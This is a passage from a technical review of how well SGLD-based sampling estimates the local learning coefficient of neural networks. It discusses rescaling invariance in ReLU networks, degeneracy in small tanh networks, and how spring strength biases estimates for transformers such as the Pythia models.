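Larsson's *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) narrows the gap only in part. It studies an idealized process with infinitely small steps and an exact gradient. This process never runs off to infinity in finite time, even when the gradient grows faster than linearly, so the divergence in the example comes entirely from the finite steps. As the weight on the loss goes to infinity, the process stays on the set of minima. Larsson derives a candidate for how it moves there, in which it drifts toward more degenerate minima and becomes trapped among them.

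For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a process that starts at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.5, where the LLC is 1/2, would move along the line w₁ = 0 to the origin and then stay on the line w₂ = 0, where the LLC is 1/4. This qualifies Furman and Lau's advice that extra steps never reduce accuracy, because a very long chain could reach a more degenerate minimum nearby and give an estimate of the LLC there instead of at w*. Chains that move 0.03 in a flat direction are unlikely to get that far.

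Larsson does not prove that the process converges to this candidate, and the analysis leaves out finite steps and minibatches, the approximations that make SGLD practical. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, still describe SGLD-based estimation as having no convergence guarantee. They give an algorithm that computes the exact local coefficient for any polynomial loss in two parameters. It provides new cases for calibrating samplers, including minima where the LLC is less than half the codimension, which never happens in a deep linear network. But the algorithm does not extend to models with more than two parameters.

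## What carries over to nonlinear networks and transformers

Exact learning coefficients are rarely known outside deep linear networks, so researchers have mostly judged estimates on nonlinear networks indirectly. For example, they check whether the estimate stays the same when the network's weights change but the function it computes does not.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

The ReLU rescaling described earlier also works on whole layers. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive number α and multiplying the next layer's weights by α leaves the outputs unchanged, but it changes measures of flatness based on the Hessian. If the loss is aw² for some weight w in the first layer, it becomes aα²w′² in terms of the rescaled weight w′ = w/α, so at α = 100 the curvature is 10,000 times larger. Dinh and colleagues used this symmetry in 2017 to undermine the idea that flatness, measured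 this way, explains why networks generalize.

Rescaling does not change the LLC. It multiplies every small volume by the same constant, which changes the factor c in the volume law but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC also stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse.

To see whether the estimates share this property, Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers in small ReLU networks, varying α over eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed constant within statistical error.

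Furman and Lau got this result by adding a preconditioner to SGLD. The preconditioner is a diagonal matrix A that multiplies both the gradient step and the variance of the noise, and they set its entries by hand from the known α. Plain SGLD instead uses one step size for all parameters. At α = 10,000, the first layer's curvature is 10⁸ times larger and the second layer's is 10⁸ times smaller. The step size would have to shrink by a factor of 10⁸ to keep the first layer stable, and exploring the second layer would then take about 10¹⁶ times as many steps.

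A change of variables shows how much this test can reveal. Write the rescaled weights as w′ = Dw, where D multiplies the first layer by 1/α and the second by α. The gradient with respect to w′ is then D⁻¹ times the gradient with respect to w. Leaving out the spring, multiplying the ordinary SGLD update by D gives

Δw′ = −(ε/2) · D² · nβ∇′L + √ε · Dη

This is the preconditioned update with A = D². The rescaled chain is the original chain in different coordinates, so with the same random numbers it produces the same sequence of losses. The two estimates therefore agree whether or not they are accurate. The experiment can reveal a coding error, but it does not show that plain SGLD is invariant.

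The spring breaks this equivalence. In the original coordinates, its strength becomes γ/α² in the first layer and γα² in the second. If α ranges over eight orders of magnitude, some value of α makes the spring at least 10⁸ times stronger in one layer. With γ = 1, such a spring would distort the estimate or make the chain diverge. Furman and Lau give no value of γ for this experiment, but their estimates stayed constant, which suggests that the spring was negligible or that they rescaled it too.

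The preconditioner also appears to be inverted. Furman and Lau print α² for the first layer and 1/α² for the second, but their rescaling requires 1/α² and α². With the printed values, α = 10 would make the first layer's effective step 10,000 times larger. Lau and colleagues repeat these exponents and also leave A out of the noise term. These are probably misprints, since either mistake in the code would have made the estimates depend strongly on α.

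In practice, a sampler has to estimate suitable step sizes. The RMSProp version would only partly correct for rescaling. It divides each step by the typical gradient size, which grows in proportion to α, but a full correction needs a divisor proportional to α². Its estimates can therefore still depend on how a network's weights are scaled from layer to layer.

### Exact values and missing kinds of degeneracy

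Furman and Lau claimed accuracy only for deep linear networks. They wrote that no one could test the accuracy of estimates for nonlinear networks until mathematicians derived exact coefficients for them. Aoyagi, Watanabe and others had calculated coefficients for networks with one hidden layer as early as 2005, but Furman and Lau knew of none for deep nonlinear networks.

An estimator that succeeds on deep linear networks may still fail on other networks, because deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy. In particular, their LLC is never below half the codimension. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn readers to consider this when extrapolating from their benchmark.

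A small nonlinear network is enough to show the difference. Take

f(x) = b₁ tanh(a₁x) + b₂ tanh(a₂x)

and let the target be zero for every x. One minimum has a₁ = a₂ = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. Since tanh(z) is approximately z − z³/3 for small z, the output near this minimum is approximately

(b₁a₁ + b₂a₂)x − (b₁a₁³ + b₂a₂³)x³/3

The loss rises with the square of b₁a₁ + b₂a₂. When this sum is zero, a₁ is about −2a₂ and the output is about 2a₂³x³, so the loss rises with the sixth power of a₂. Changing b₁ and b₂ has no effect while a₁ and a₂ are zero. The square contributes 1/2 to the LLC and the sixth power contributes 1/6, so the LLC is 2/3. The optimal parameters near this minimum form a plane of codimension 2, and half the codimension is 1, which is larger than the LLC.

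This plane has no crossings, yet the loss is extremely flat in one of the directions away from it. That cannot happen in a deep linear network, because wherever its set of optimal parameters is smooth, the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from the set.

A sampler that works well on linear networks could fail to detect the extra flatness. In the largest experiments of 2024, a chain moved only about 0.03 in a flat direction. With those settings, a direction in which the loss is a⁶ would add about 0.001 to the estimate instead of the correct 1/6.

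*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes a way to detect such flatness without sampling. The method finds a direction in which a trained network's weights have stopped affecting its predictions, moves the weights a distance t along it, and measures how quickly the predictions become sensitive to further movement. If the loss grows like t^(2k), this sensitivity (the Fisher information) grows like t^(2(k−1)), so its slope on a log-log plot gives k. For a transformer block with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, the method estimated k as 1.95, where theory gives 2. For an inactive unit with a squared ReLU, it estimated k as 3, which corresponds to a sixth-power loss. Higher-order flatness therefore occurs in trained nonlinear networks.

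These readings do not directly give the LLC. For the loss w₁²w₂², k is 2 along the diagonal, which suggests a coefficient of 1/(2k) = 1/4, but the LLC at the origin is 1/2. The full coefficient also depends on how the flat directions meet. Shirodkar recovers known exact values where the whole structure can be listed, which is not yet possible for a large trained network.

### Image classifiers

Without exact values, one can still check whether the estimates behave as a complexity measure should. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Researchers already believed that these settings favour simpler solutions.

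In another experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network of 1.9 million parameters to recognize handwritten digits. They compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with entropy-SGD, a method designed to find regions of low free energy. Across 80 runs of each, entropy-SGD reached solutions with lower estimated learning coefficients, as expected. All the estimates were around 1,000.

Both results fit the theory, but a biased sampler could produce the same pattern. The ResNet chains had at most 3,000 steps, and an estimate from a short chain depends on curvature. If higher learning rates lead to minima with less curvature, the estimates would fall even if the LLC stayed the same. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calibrate the ResNet estimates and recommend comparing only networks that differ in one factor.

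### Transformers

Lau and colleagues also estimated the LLC of a small language model, a two-layer transformer with 3.36 million parameters. It was "attention-only", without the feed-forward layers found in most transformers. They trained it from ten random starting points on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. The ten estimates were close together, and each was a small fraction of the parameter count.

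Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the local learning coefficient for models as large as 6.9 billion parameters. They used the Pythia language models, the smallest of which has 14 million parameters, and made estimates at many points in training. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on one H200 GPU.

Both studies used sampler settings far from those that had worked on deep linear networks:

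| | Largest deep linear networks | 3.36-million-parameter transformer | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Plain SGLD | Plain SGLD | RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD |
| Spring strength γ | 1 | 100 | 300 |
| Weight on the loss, nβ | 72,400 | About 22, if n = 100 | 30 |
| Samples per chain | 50,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Curvature a at which the spring halves a direction's contribution | 0.000007 | 2.3 | 5 |

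The last row applies the earlier formula for the spring's effect on a direction with loss aw². For the small transformer, Lau and colleagues report β = 1/log 100, which suggests they set n to the batch size of 100. The spring in the Pythia runs is about 700,000 times stronger, relative to the loss, than in the largest linear networks.

A strong spring makes chains look well behaved, but the resulting estimate depends heavily on the spring. In the small transformer, with γ = 100 and a step size of 0.001, the spread along a completely flat direction comes within 10% of its final value in about 22 steps. The loss trace then levels off quickly and repeated runs agree.

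The Pythia estimates are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues describe such values as unrealistic. They used an nβ of 30, the value the theory gives for a dataset of about 150 examples. With that setting, an estimate of 100 means by definition that the sampled parameters had an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained model. Since the loss is an average over tokens (words or pieces of words), this corresponds to dividing the probability of the correct next token by about 28. Parameters that perform so badly provide little information about the loss in the limit of small tolerance, which is what defines the LLC.

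Urdshals and colleagues sought independent support for the LLC estimates by testing how well the models withstand compression. They rounded each parameter to one of a limited number of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. Models with higher LLC estimates needed more values. Over selected ranges of training, linear fits to this relationship had an R² of at least 0.98.

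This is evidence that the estimates track something real, but it is weaker than the fit suggests. Both quantities rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues get similar curves when they plot the required number of values against training time instead of the LLC. Their theory also cannot explain the size of the effect. Its leading term gives the bits needed per parameter as

(λ/d) · log₂(1/tolerance)

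At a tolerance of 0.5 the logarithm is 1, and λ is at most d/2, so this term is never more than half a bit. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the estimated λ is 500, it is less than a ten-millionth of a bit. Other compression methods gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relationship flattened late in training for the largest model. Their results from removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

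Hitchcock and Hoogland compared samplers on a four-layer attention-only transformer. They estimated the LLC for individual attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, by varying only one head's weights at a time. They present results for one head at step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. With plain SGLD, the curve of LLC estimates over training changed with the step size. The RMSProp version gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes and had fewer spikes in its loss traces.

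The RMSProp version is easier to use because its estimates are consistent, but that does not show they are accurate. The same sampler overestimated the LLC at generic minima in small linear networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland had no exact values for the transformer to compare the estimates with.

### Comparing one checkpoint with another

When following one network through training, researchers only need the LLC estimates to be in the right order. Lau and colleagues cite work by Jesse Hoogland and others that used these estimates to detect when transformers develop in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Urdshals and colleagues cite a study of attention heads by George Wang and others as evidence that certain algorithmic abilities emerge at the same time as sharp changes in the LLC.

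Such coincidences are a good reason to use the estimate as a detector, but they do not show that the LLC itself changed. In Furman and Lau's training experiment, the estimate correctly marked each new stage even though the exact LLC probably stayed constant.

Urdshals and colleagues keep the sampler settings fixed throughout training, hypothesizing that any bias will then not affect comparisons. But the bias depends on curvature, which can change during training. Suppose one checkpoint has 1,000 quadratic directions with a = 10 and another has 2,000 with a = 1, and all other directions are flat. Their LLCs are 500 and 1,000. With the Pythia settings and perfect sampling, the estimates would be about 333 and 167, ranking the checkpoints in the wrong order.

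However, a strong spring is useful because a language model is rarely at an exact minimum when training stops. By Cai's formula, a remaining gradient of length g lowers the estimate by 3g² with the Pythia settings, but by about 5 billion times g² with the settings for the largest linear networks. The settings that worked on linear networks would therefore be useless for a language model with even a small remaining gradient.

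The synthetic tests also satisfy two assumptions of the theory that may not hold for language models trained on real text. First, Watanabe's theorem requires that all optimal parameters make the same predictions. Furman and Lau note that this holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, as in all their synthetic experiments. For a language model, it has to be assumed. Second, the theory treats data points as independent, but tokens in a text depend on one another. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one data point, but leave open whether this is adequate for measuring a model's capabilities.

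Researchers can at least check whether a comparison depends on the spring by repeating it with a smaller γ. In the example with two checkpoints, reducing γ from 300 to 3 would give estimates of about 498 and 952, in the right order, but would also make them 100 times more sensitive to any remaining gradient.
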